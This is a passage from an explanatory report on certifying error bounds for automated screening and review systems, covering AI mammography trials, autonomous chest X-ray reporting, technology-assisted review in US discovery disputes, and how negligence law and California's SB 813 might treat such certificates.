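Further tests on recalled women reveal false alarms within weeks, but women with normal results don't have those tests, so a missed cancer goes undetected until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. PRAIM's minimum follow-up was 200 days, long enough to record the diagnoses of recalled women but not to count interval cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to study after two to three years.

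These late diagnoses are a large share of the total. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from 2011 to 2016 in which the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers, despite double reading. Suppose that screened women have 1,000 cancers, of which radiologists find 700. If the machine marks 21 of those 700 as normal, along with 150 of the other 300, it misses 3% of the cancers that radiologists found and about 17% of all the cancers.

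The choice of follow-up period can also change radiologists' measured sensitivity. A single reader found 87.2% of the cancers in the data that Leibig and colleagues used. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on British examinations with 39 months of follow-up, and there the first reader found 43.7% of the cancers and the system found 54.1%. The populations differ, but much of the gap between the two readers probably comes from counting cancers that surfaced later.

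Not every interval cancer is a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. Anyone stating a bound on missed cancers therefore has to specify whether the other 69% count as errors.

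### How the thresholds were set, and what a bound would have added

Both deployed systems use thresholds based on workload. For PRAIM, the developers used earlier German data to choose thresholds that would mark about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. MASAI used the vendor's scale, which is meant to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. In the trial's interim data, only 7.2% scored 10, so fewer women than expected had a second reader.

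*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists how 13 screening studies chose their thresholds. Seven used the vendor's default or a value fixed on other data, and two had no cutoff because the AI only displayed its findings. One of the others (Yala et al., 2019) set the cutoff at the lowest score of any cancer that radiologists had found in the validation data. With 59 independent cancers, that rule can guarantee without further testing, at 95% confidence, that the cutoff misses at most 5% of such cancers. The largest of 59 reactor runs gives a 0.95/0.95 limit for the same reason.

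MASAI reported finite-sample intervals for the performance of the whole workflow, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method. The trial could have stopped early if AI-supported screening had detected only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The interim rate was 6.1 per 1,000, with an exact 95% interval from 5.4 to 6.9. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM stated a bound on how many cancers the machine would miss if nobody read the examinations it rated low-risk.

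The published counts are enough to calculate one. Cancer is rare, so the table uses the share of cancers missed instead of the predictive value, as in head CT triage.

| Examinations that nobody would read | Cancers that radiologists found in them | Share of all detected cancers | Exact upper bound (δ = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, marked normal | 45 in 262,055 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| MASAI interim data, scores 1–7 | 6 in 30,464 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
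| MASAI interim data, scores 1–9 | 36 in 36,815 | 14.8% | 19.0% |

With these bounds, a programme considering automation would have had a specific figure to accept or reject. For example, MASAI's cutoff for a second reader would clearly be unsuitable for deciding which examinations need no reader. But the bounds cover only cancers that radiologists found at screening. Bounding all missed cancers would also require the machine's scores for the interval cancers.

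The bounds also apply only to sites and equipment similar to those used for calibration. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites, without influencing care, its scores had shifted enough that the thresholds needed recalibration.

### What a trial measures and what a bound measures

A randomised trial compares patient outcomes under two workflows, and its results include the effects of how people react to the machine. A calibration bound limits one error rate for one version of the machine at one threshold, and involves no comparison with another workflow.

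In PRAIM's AI group, a bound on errors among the normal tags would reflect the 20 cancers that automation would have missed, but not the 204 that radiologists diagnosed after a safety-net warning. Eisemann and colleagues believe those 204 would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other reader might have caught some of them. A trial measures both effects, but its result also depends on the radiologists who took part. MASAI had 16, most of them experienced, all at one centre.

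A bound can detect machine errors that are too rare to affect a trial's result. If nobody had read the examinations tagged normal in PRAIM, about 0.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women screened would have been missed. Even if all of these became interval cancers, they would raise MASAI's control rate of 1.76 per 1,000 by less than 6%. MASAI needed about 100,000 women for an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase, so a trial of that size could easily miss an increase this small. England began a larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

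A bound is also quicker to update. Vara released ten software updates during PRAIM, and the AI models changed three times, so the version a trial tested may no longer be in use when the interval cancers are known. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them. Because the women's outcomes are already known, researchers could compute a bound on a new version's missed cancers within days. That bound would not show how radiologists would work with the new version.

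### Chest X-rays with no radiologist

Some software goes further and reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit's product was the first to receive a European CE mark for this use, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. British rules still require a person to sign off each report.

Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software with its threshold set for high sensitivity flagged more than 99% of abnormal X-rays and cleared between 28% and 67% of normal ones. Their review gives no outcomes for patients whose X-rays the software reported alone.

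Even if a system missed only 5 of 1,000 abnormal X-rays, an observed sensitivity of 99.5%, this would not certify a miss rate of at most 1%, because the exact upper bound is 1.05% at δ = 5%. The measured sensitivity also depends on which X-rays a study counts as normal. Some studies exclude any with chronic changes, while others accept minor findings.

Once radiologists stop reading these X-rays, hospitals also lose the routine audits that compare one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. If they read 598 correctly and find no abnormality, the exact upper bound on that period's error rate is 0.5% at δ = 5%.

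## Document review in lawsuits: courts weighing error-rate evidence

Since 2012, US courts have weighed sampling evidence about technology-assisted review, one kind of system that defers to humans. Lawyers use it in discovery, the process in which each side of a federal lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may have to search millions of emails, more than its lawyers can read. The lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those labels to rank the others. The lawyers then read the highest-ranked documents, hand over the relevant ones, and set aside the lower-ranked documents unread.

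The discarded documents are the accepted cases, because the machine alone decides that they are irrelevant, and the documents that lawyers read are the deferred cases. Some newer systems replace the ranking with a language model that classifies each document using a written description of what is relevant.

### Recall and elusion

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, so it is the accepted-case error rate.

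A low elusion rate doesn't imply high recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. The review selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant. The other 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 discarded ones, so the elusion rate is only 5% but recall is 55%.

Lawyers can estimate elusion with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the total number of relevant documents. In a second example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and lawyers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discarded ones. The estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. That interval is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in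 the figure of 10,000, which also came from a sample.

Lawyers need a random sample with about 385 relevant documents to estimate recall directly to within five percentage points, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021). If 1% of documents are relevant, they have to label about 38,500 to find that many.

### A stopping rule that certifies recall

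A party that only needs to show that recall is at least 80% can use a smaller sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, propose a rule for deciding when to stop reading. Before the review starts, lawyers label random documents until they have found a chosen number of relevant ones, which they reserve as a test. Other lawyers then review the collection without knowing which documents are reserved, and stop once they have found enough of them.

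Suppose there are 14 reserved documents and the review stops once it has reached all of them. It stops before 80% recall only if all 14 are among the first 80% of relevant documents it reaches. Each reserved document has an 80% chance of being in that group, so the probability for all 14 is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 documents it would be 5.5%, so 14 is the minimum needed for 95% confidence in 80% recall. The same calculation gives 29 documents for 90% recall and 59 for 95%.

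The guarantee holds however well the documents are ranked and however lawyers choose what to read next. A poor ranking only makes the review longer. But the reserved documents must be a random sample of the relevant ones, and their labels must be correct. If a lawyer reserves an irrelevant document by mistake, reviewers may have to read almost the whole collection to reach it.

With more reserved documents, the review can stop before it has reached all of them. The guarantee is 80% recall with 95% confidence in every row of this table.

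| Reserved relevant documents | Number to reach before stopping | Average recall at that point | Labels needed if 1% are relevant | Labels needed if 10% are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 | 140 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 2,200 | 220 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 | 1,580 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 | 4,570 |

A larger sample therefore saves reading by reducing how far the review overshoots its target. The saving can be large because the last relevant documents tend to be far apart in the ranking. Lewis and colleagues tested the rule on nine topics in a collection of news stories, with 100 random samples of each size. On one topic, the longest review with 14 reserved documents required reading 14 times as many documents as the longest one with 30. On a topic that appeared in only 0.24% of stories, a sample of 14 required the least reading,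 because finding each additional relevant document meant labelling about 410 others. Increasing the sample from 14 to 21 usually meant more reading, since the review still had to reach every reserved document.

### Why a common stopping rule falls short

Many reviewers stop as soon as the share of reserved documents they have found reaches their target. With ten reserved documents and a target of 80%, they stop when they find the eighth. True recall at that point averages 73% and is below 80% about two thirds of the time. It falls short because they check the estimate repeatedly and stop the first time it is high enough, which is often when it is too high by chance.

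Repeated elusion tests have the same problem. Some parties sample the discarded documents and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise they use the sample as training data, continue the review and test again. Suppose each sample has 299 documents and the true elusion rate stays at 1%. Each sample has a 5% chance of containing nothing relevant, so the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 23%. A court that sees only the last test can't tell how many came before it.

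### Da Silva Moore and Rio Tinto

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response to a request for documents. The signature certifies that the response is proper to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". The rule doesn't mention recall or any other error rate.

The first court to approve technology-assisted review had to decide what this rule required of it. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), five women accused an advertising group of discrimination, and the defendant had about three million emails to search. The parties agreed that the defendant could use the software but disagreed about how. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved a protocol that trained the software in seven rounds and ended with an elusion test on 2,399 discarded documents.

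The plaintiffs objected that Rule 26(g) required the defendant's lawyers to certify their production as complete and correct, and that approving the protocol gave those lawyers unlawful "cover". Peck replied that no lawyer could honestly certify a search of over three million emails as complete, whatever the method, and that the rule doesn't require it. The phrase "complete and correct" applies only to the initial disclosures that each side must make without being asked. For responses to requests, the rule requires an effort that is reasonable given the needs of the case. To compare the software with the alternatives, Peck cited a 1985 study in which experienced searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%. He also cited research in which software was at least as accurate as lawyers reading everything.

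The defendant had wanted to review only the top 40,000 documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to approve this limit before anyone knew how many relevant documents it would leave unreviewed. He also refused to fix in advance how many relevant documents the final sample could contain, because the acceptable number would depend partly on what the documents were. One "hot" document might justify retraining the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

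An upper bound on the error rate from a single fresh sample is valid even if the court decides afterwards what error rate is tolerable. But if the result is poor and the party resumes the review, the next test needs its own share of the failure allowance.

By 2015, judges had largely accepted that parties could use the software. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (Peck, 2015), the judge approved a protocol that two mining companies had negotiated. A summary on Mondaq quotes him as calling it "black letter law" that courts will permit the method when the producing party wants it. Courts were still split on how much that party must reveal about its training documents. The protocol set no level of recall, according to a commentary on JD Supra, so the ruling gives no benchmark for later cases.

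### City of Rockford: who pays for the test

The cost of an elusion test was the main issue in a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*. The plaintiffs accused a drug company of raising the price of a medicine through racketeering and antitrust violations. Both sides had agreed to search with keywords instead of ranking software. The plaintiffs also wanted the company to test a random sample of the documents that the keywords missed, but the company objected to the expense.

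Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston ordered the test. He reasoned that any search misses some relevant documents and that a random sample is a way to estimate how many. He therefore considered the test part of a reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g), whether software or keywords had selected the documents. Johnston quoted the words "complete and correct", which Peck had said don't apply to discovery responses. The disagreement made little practical difference, because both judges held that a production need not be perfect.

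Johnston then used the factors in Rule 26(b)(1) to decide whether the test was proportionate. The case was important, the possible damages were very large, and the company had ample resources and most of the documents. It had offered no evidence that the test would be burdensome. The company therefore had to pay for the sample, but Johnston said he might consider shifting costs if the plaintiffs asked for more searches afterwards.

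The order required a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2%, which takes a sample of about 2,400 documents. At the defendant's estimate of $5 per document in *Da Silva Moore*, reading them would cost about $12,000.

That margin poorly describes what the sample can prove, because the sample size comes from a formula for the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. In a discard pile of 600,000, an error of two percentage points would be 12,000 documents. When the sample contains few relevant documents, the exact binomial bound is much tighter.

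### Two relevant documents in 2,397

*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in the Northern District of Illinois, shows the difference. Favro was the special master, an expert appointed to handle the parties' disputes over documents. Deal Genius had searched its emails by keyword and produced 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its discard pile and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

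The exact upper bound on that rate is about 0.26% at δ = 5%. In a pile of 100,000 discarded documents, the best estimate would be 83 missed relevant documents, and the upper bound would be about 260. With 260 missed, recall would be 79% if the review had found 1,000 relevant documents, but only 28% if it had found 100. For Deal Genius's own pile, the best estimate was about 490 missed documents and the upper bound about 1,550.

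O2COOL then proposed another search term, which returned 28 documents from the discard pile, all relevant. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, Favro noted that the elusion test's sample had contained none of the 28 and called the test's result potentially misleading.

The 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample. The sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28 even if Deal Genius drew it perfectly. An elusion test estimates how many relevant documents remain, and this one had already implied that there were hundreds that a targeted search could find.

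Favro's decision to order a further search was still sound. The second new term O2COOL wanted matched only 18 more documents, or 50 including attachments and related messages. They might show that the alleged infringement was deliberate, and reading them would take very little work. Deal Genius objected that O2COOL had missed a seven-day deadline for raising problems with the test. Favro held that Deal Genius had given up this objection by running the first new search, and said he preferred to decide such disputes on their merits.

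### Which errors the producing party must look for

In August 2026, the federal district court in Washington, D.C. limited how much testing a party can demand. Berman describes the case, *In re Class Action Settlement Administration Litigation*, in *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied*. Both sides accepted that they had to sample the documents they had coded as irrelevant, but the plaintiffs wanted two more samples.

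One request was for a sample of the documents that reviewers had coded as relevant, to see how many were actually irrelevant. The court refused because the federal rules don't prohibit a party from producing too many documents. In its view, Rule 26(g) requires a party to confirm that its "false-negative rate falls within acceptable limits", and rereading documents the party already plans to produce can't reveal relevant documents that reviewers missed. The court gave no number for those limits.

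The other sample would have come from documents excluded before the review began. The parties had already agreed to test them before the review, and the court saw no reason to pay for a second test afterward. It acknowledged that other authorities disagree.

A certificate for the ranking software covers only the documents that reach it, so the documents excluded by keywords also need to be tested at some point. If keywords retain 50% of the relevant documents and the software finds 70% of those, recall for the whole search is 35%.

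### When reviewers' mistakes inflate recall

Lawyers can also miss relevant documents that the software shows them. Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, makes this objection in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026). Many recall estimates sample only the unread documents, and so assume that reviewers correctly judged every document they read.

Forrest imagines a collection of five million documents. Reviewers code 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody reads the other four million. Samples show that 90% of the documents coded relevant, 40% of those coded irrelevant and 2% of the unread ones are relevant. The estimated recall depends on which of these samples the calculation uses.

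| Samples used | Estimated recall |
|---|---|
| Unread documents only | 76% |
| Unread documents and those coded irrelevant | 40% |
| All three groups | 37% |

Nearly all of the drop comes from relevant documents that reviewers rejected. In this example, the sample that the Washington court refused to order would change the estimate by only three points. But the example assumes very poor reviewing, in which 40% of the rejected documents were relevant. If 5% were relevant, recall would be 66%.

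Real reviews have shown gaps of this kind. Forrest cites a 2024 study in which estimates based only on unread documents were too high by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons. In a review that the law firm Redgrave studied in June 2026, the software reported 100% recall because a sample of unread documents contained nothing relevant. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without seeing the earlier decisions, put recall at 64%. Part of the gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as relevant, since the expert can also be wrong. But even if the reviewers had made no mistakes, finding nothing relevant in a sample of unread documents could not have proved 100% recall.

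Some courts have accepted the objection. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation in 2025, a magistrate judge rejected a defendant's plan to test only the unread documents and required samples from all three groups. She was reluctant to impose the other side's method, but held that the defendant had not shown that its own was reasonable.

The stopping rule of Lewis and colleagues has the same limitation. It counts a relevant document as found when a reviewer reads it, so its 80% guarantee applies to the share of relevant documents that reviewers read. If they read 80% but recognise only three quarters of those, the party produces only 60% of the relevant documents. Counting a reserved document as found only when the reviewer codes it as relevant would account for both unread and misjudged documents. The review might then never reach its stopping point, but that would show that the reviewers were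 missing too many relevant documents.

Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software vendor Relativity, recommend that the people checking a sample should not know how the review classified each document. The checkers can look at where they disagreed with the review afterwards if they record every label they change. The sample, like any calibration set, must be separate from the training data, which here includes documents used to refine a language model's instructions.

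### Where the analogy with harm to people stops

Statistical guarantees are easier to establish for document review than for patient care, because the discarded documents are a fixed collection once the review ends. Lawyers can draw a random sample from the same documents that the bound covers, while a hospital has to calibrate on past patients and apply the bound to future ones. In document review, distribution shift can arise only if the party adds more documents later.

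Courts can also often fix the error. If an elusion test finds a relevant email, the party hands it over, and the judge can order another search or extend a deadline. The missed email may just repeat what other documents show. But a patient whose bleed the machine missed may already have suffered permanent harm, and correct diagnoses for other patients don't make up for it.

Proportionality also works differently in discovery. Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed recall target but note that people often treat 75% or 80% as enough. A system that detected cancer with 80% recall would miss a fifth of all cases and would need a very different justification. In discovery, both sides have lawyers who can negotiate the search and challenge its results, and the judge weighs the cost of further searching against what the lawsuit is worth. A person injured by an automated decision has usually had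 no say in the error rate that was tolerated, and in a negligence claim the court asks whether the operator took reasonable care to avoid that injury.

The rulings also don't establish that a jury may hear such evidence. In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs argued that the software had to meet the *Daubert* standard, under which judges exclude unreliable expert testimony. Peck disagreed because the emails' admissibility didn't depend on how the defendant had found them. He added that the standard would apply if an expert presented the results of the search method at trial. An operator who relied on an error bound to defend against an injury claim would probably need similar expert testimony.

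## Negligence and state AI laws: a guarantee as evidence of reasonable care

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused them foreseeable harm. They must show that each of these is more likely than not. If the defendant ran a deferring system with a valid certificate, the certificate bears on each point differently and helps the injured person on some of them.

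Suppose a pharmacy chain receives 100,000 prescription renewal requests a year. Its system approves the requests it is confident about and passes the rest to a pharmacist. The chain has a certificate that the per-case harm rate is at most 2%, with 95% confidence, which means no more than about 2,000 wrong automatic approvals a year. Most of these lead to a wasted trip or an extra appointment, and the average cost to the patient is $100. But one patient has a severe reaction to a drug she should have stopped taking. The system approved her request without a pharmacist seeing it, and she sues the chain.

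### Duty and foreseeability

The certificate has little bearing on whether the chain owes its patients a duty of care. California law makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI certification. The chain therefore owes ordinary care whether or not it has measured its error rate.

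The certificate helps the patient show that the harm was foreseeable. Defendants can sometimes escape liability by arguing that nobody could have expected the harm. The chain can't easily argue this, because it wrote down before her injury that the machine would wrongly approve some requests, and how many such errors the chain would accept. This tolerance alone doesn't prove that the chain foresaw severe reactions as well as wasted trips. Its $100 estimate of the average cost might, since someone had to list the possible consequences to calculate it.

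Calibration data can also increase what a court expects the operator to know. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that English courts judge defendants in light of any relevant knowledge they have beyond the ordinary. If the chain's data showed that errors were common among patients who take many drugs, a court could ask what the chain did about them. An operator that never calibrated would not have to explain such data, but it could hardly claim that wrong automatic decisions were an unknown risk.

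### Breach and the Learned Hand test

The patient's simplest argument on breach is that the chain should have set a stricter threshold. US courts sometimes assess such arguments with Judge Learned Hand's test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, a defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

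Here the precaution is to lower the tolerance from 2% to 1%. Suppose pharmacists would then have to review another 15,000 requests a year at $4 each, for a total of $60,000. If the true harm rates equal the two tolerances, the change prevents 1,000 wrong approvals, which would have cost patients $100,000. By this calculation the chain was negligent, even though its certificate was valid. The bound shows that the harm rate was probably no higher than 2%, but not whether 2% was low enough.

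The test uses the loss that the chain could have expected beforehand, averaged over everyone at risk, regardless of how much the patient lost.

The calculation also treats the tolerances as the actual harm rates, but a tolerance is an upper limit, and the actual rate is usually lower. The table shows two possible calibration sets, either of which would have let the chain certify 2% at its current threshold and 1% at the stricter one, with δ = 5%.

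| Calibration requests | Wrong approvals at current threshold | Wrong approvals at stricter threshold | Estimated errors prevented per 100,000 requests | Estimated saving for patients | Cost of extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 800 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| 300 | 1 | 0 | 333 | $33,000 | $60,000 |

The best estimate is that the extra reviews were worth their cost with the larger set but not with the smaller one, where a single extra error at the current threshold would have reversed the result. A court needs the counts as well as the two tolerances, because the tolerances alone wouldn't distinguish these situations.

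Pharmacists also make mistakes. If the harm rates equal the tolerances, the 15,000 extra requests contain 1,000 that the machine would have wrongly approved. If the pharmacists wrongly approve 400 of the 15,000 (2.7%), the reviews prevent 600 errors, just enough to break even. So the chain needs evidence of how accurate its pharmacists are on these harder requests.

A tolerance of 1% may also be the wrong alternative. A $4 review is worth paying for when the machine has more than a 4% chance of making a $100 error, assuming the pharmacist would catch it. Suppose the 10,000 extra requests on which the machine is least confident contain 850 errors, and the other 5,000 contain 150. Reviewing the first group costs $40,000 and saves $85,000, while reviewing the second costs $20,000 and saves $15,000. The chain should then have reviewed only the first group, which would have lowered the harm rate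 to 1.15%.

The patient's best argument may be that using a single threshold for all patients, even if reasonable on average, was careless towards people like her. If she takes many drugs, and a wrong approval costs such patients $2,000 on average, reviewing their requests is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.2%. The chain can't rebut this argument with its certificate, which covers only the average over all requests.

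Courts don't apply any of this mechanically. English judges weigh the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the defendant's activity, which Berz describes as "a framework for reasoned judgment". The dollar figures are estimates that each side will dispute. Still, an operator that made such a comparison before choosing its tolerance can at least explain the choice.

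### When the machine makes fewer errors than people

The chain might reply that pharmacists working alone used to approve 3% of requests wrongly, so its patients are now safer. Berz considers the related question of whether a doctor is negligent for not following a machine more accurate than the average doctor. In a 2019 article that Berz quotes, Froomkin and others predicted that malpractice law would come to require the better technology in some areas of diagnosis. Berz disagrees, arguing that the standard of reasonableness "cannot be collapsed into statistical superiority". In her view, a duty to use or follow a machine arises only when an institution has validated it and doctors have enough information to judge its output in context.

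That argument concerns doctors who ignore a machine, but it also weakens the chain's defence. Berz warns that overall gains can hide systematic harm to minority groups. Suppose the machine wrongly approves 1% of requests from most patients but 10% from the one patient in twenty who takes many drugs. The overall rate is 1.45%, about half the pharmacists' old rate and well within the tolerance. But if pharmacists used to be equally accurate for everyone, the risk for patients who take many drugs has more than tripled.

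Even if the machine were safer than past practice for every group, that wouldn't settle the claim, because the Learned Hand test compares what the chain did with what it could have done at reasonable cost. If a $4 review could have prevented a serious error, the chain can be found negligent even though it used to make more errors.

English law offers professionals some protection under *Bolam* (1957), which held that a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, which presupposes that the experts weighed the risks against the benefits. A certificate provides a measurement of the risk, but if nobody recorded why a 2% risk was acceptable, a court has no evidence that anyone weighed it against the benefits.

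A low probability of harm isn't enough either. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999), which concerned a patient with a head injury whose doctor didn't refer him for further tests. The chance of a serious complication was small, but the consequences were so grave that the decision had no logical defence. The same reasoning could apply to a head CT system that clears scans without human review, even if its error rate is very low.

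### Causation

The patient also has to prove that reasonable care would have prevented her injury. If her only complaint is that the threshold was too low, whether she can prove this depends largely on her request's confidence score. Suppose again that the harm rates equal the tolerances. Of the 2,000 wrong approvals, 1,000 have scores between the two thresholds and would have gone to a pharmacist under the stricter one. The machine would have approved the other 1,000 anyway, because their scores are above both thresholds. If her request is one of those, she can't prove causation on this complaint, even if the chain was careless.

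If her request would have gone to a pharmacist, she has to show that the pharmacist would probably have caught the error. She will probably succeed if pharmacists catch 85% of errors on similar requests and probably fail if they catch 40%, although some US states compensate patients for the loss of a chance.

The certificate can't resolve any of this, because it describes a population and causation concerns one request. The log is the useful evidence, and it should contain the score, the threshold in force and the model version. Berz argues that courts may draw inferences against a party that failed to keep or disclose information within its control. A chain that deleted its scores may therefore have to rebut the assumption that a stricter threshold would have helped.

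If the patient instead argues that the chain breached its duty by failing to notice a recent rise in errors, she has to show that proper monitoring would have detected the rise before her request arrived. That may be difficult, because an alarm can come thousands of cases after the error rate has risen.

California's AB 316, which LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) lists as enacted in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. According to the text on the legislative tracking site GovBuddy, they can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The chain could therefore use the patient's score to argue that a stricter threshold would have made no difference.

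### How courts use technical standards

No statute gives the chain's certificate special status, so a court would probably treat it like other evidence of compliance with a technical standard. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported US decisions in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that failure to comply is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. The chain would therefore probably need more than its certificate to win, and a patient suing a pharmacy without one would probably need other evidence of negligence.

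The classic case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also decided by Learned Hand. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. Likewise, proof that every other pharmacy also tolerated 2% would help the chain's case but would not be a complete defence.

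According to Hurwitz and Lu, the weight of a standard depends on what a party offers it to prove, whether it applies to this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. The chain's certificate would carry little weight if it came from calibration on adults and the patient were a child, or if the chain had since replaced the model. If a competitor had certified 1% for similar requests at a similar cost, the patient could also use that certificate as evidence that the chain could have done the same.

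Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially cautious about AI standards. In most industries, standards formalise what engineers have learned from years of use and accidents, but AI standards are appearing before that experience exists. Hurwitz and Lu therefore predict that parties will use AI standards mainly to support expert testimony, to show what was feasible, and to assess warnings and company governance. The survey covers a fairly small number of reported decisions, so it provides little evidence about how standards affect settlements, but its main finding fits the older cases well.

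Judges in discovery disputes have weighed similar sampling evidence, but only to decide whether a search for documents was reasonable. In an injury claim, a party relying on the bound would usually need an expert to explain it to a jury. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider several factors when assessing a method, including its known or potential error rate.

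The error rate of the expert's method is at most δ, or 5%. The method is the procedure that produced the bound, and it fails when the true harm rate is above the bound. The 2% tolerance could easily be mistaken for this error rate, but it describes the machine, whose reliability the parties are disputing.

Few forensic methods have an error rate that follows from a mathematical proof, so the exact binomial bound should do well on this factor. But the proof requires independent cases, correct labels and a correction for every threshold the chain tried. The patient's expert will look for violations, such as several requests from the same patient or a threshold that someone chose after seeing the results. Such violations bear on whether the chain applied the method reliably, which Rule 702 requires in addition to the method itself being reliable.

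Hurwitz and Lu found that disputes about standards often depend on whether the evidence would help jurors or mislead them. A juror who hears "95% confidence" could easily think the machine had a 95% chance of being right about this patient. The expert would have to explain that the 95% is how often the procedure gives a valid bound, and that neither the 95% nor the bound itself is the probability that this particular approval was correct.

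### California's SB 813

A legislature can give certification more weight than courts would. California considered doing so in SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, but lawmakers removed most of the protection before the bill passed.

The March 2025 version let the Attorney General designate private certifiers. If a certified AI system injured someone, certification gave a complete defence to any defendant who had not committed intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis objected that this would protect even a company that put self-driving cars on the road after noticing serious safety problems in their certified system.

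McNerney then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a developer took due care until someone produces evidence to the contrary. This would have changed little, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness, and the evidence they need for that would also overcome the presumption. The presumption also covered only developers, so the pharmacy chain couldn't have relied on it unless it had built the system itself.

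By January 2026, the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. Under its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if a claim alleges that someone's development, modification or use of AI caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The provision covers operators as well as developers.

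The rule is close to what Hurwitz and Lu found courts already doing. It may mainly make audits harder to exclude from evidence, since a judge can't easily rule an audit irrelevant when it is relevant by statute. Both sides can use the rule, because its wording covers the fact that someone performed an audit, whether or not the system did well. A patient could therefore rely on an audit that found problems.

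The chain's certificate wouldn't qualify yet, because the audit has to follow a standard identified under the law. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", the auditors it will recognise as experts in assessing AI risks. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards. Until then, the chain can offer its certificate as ordinary evidence.

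The law sets no acceptable error rate. A draft from June 2026 would have created a commission to write safety standards, which would have had to take into account whether a system's risk was appropriate given the likelihood and severity of harm. This requirement resembles the Learned Hand comparison, but it is not in the final law. The final law does require auditors who apply for recognition to list their proposed metrics and methods, which could include an exact bound on the harm rate.

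Audits under the California law are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard doesn't establish liability by itself.

### Ohio's HB 628 and Colorado's repealed duty

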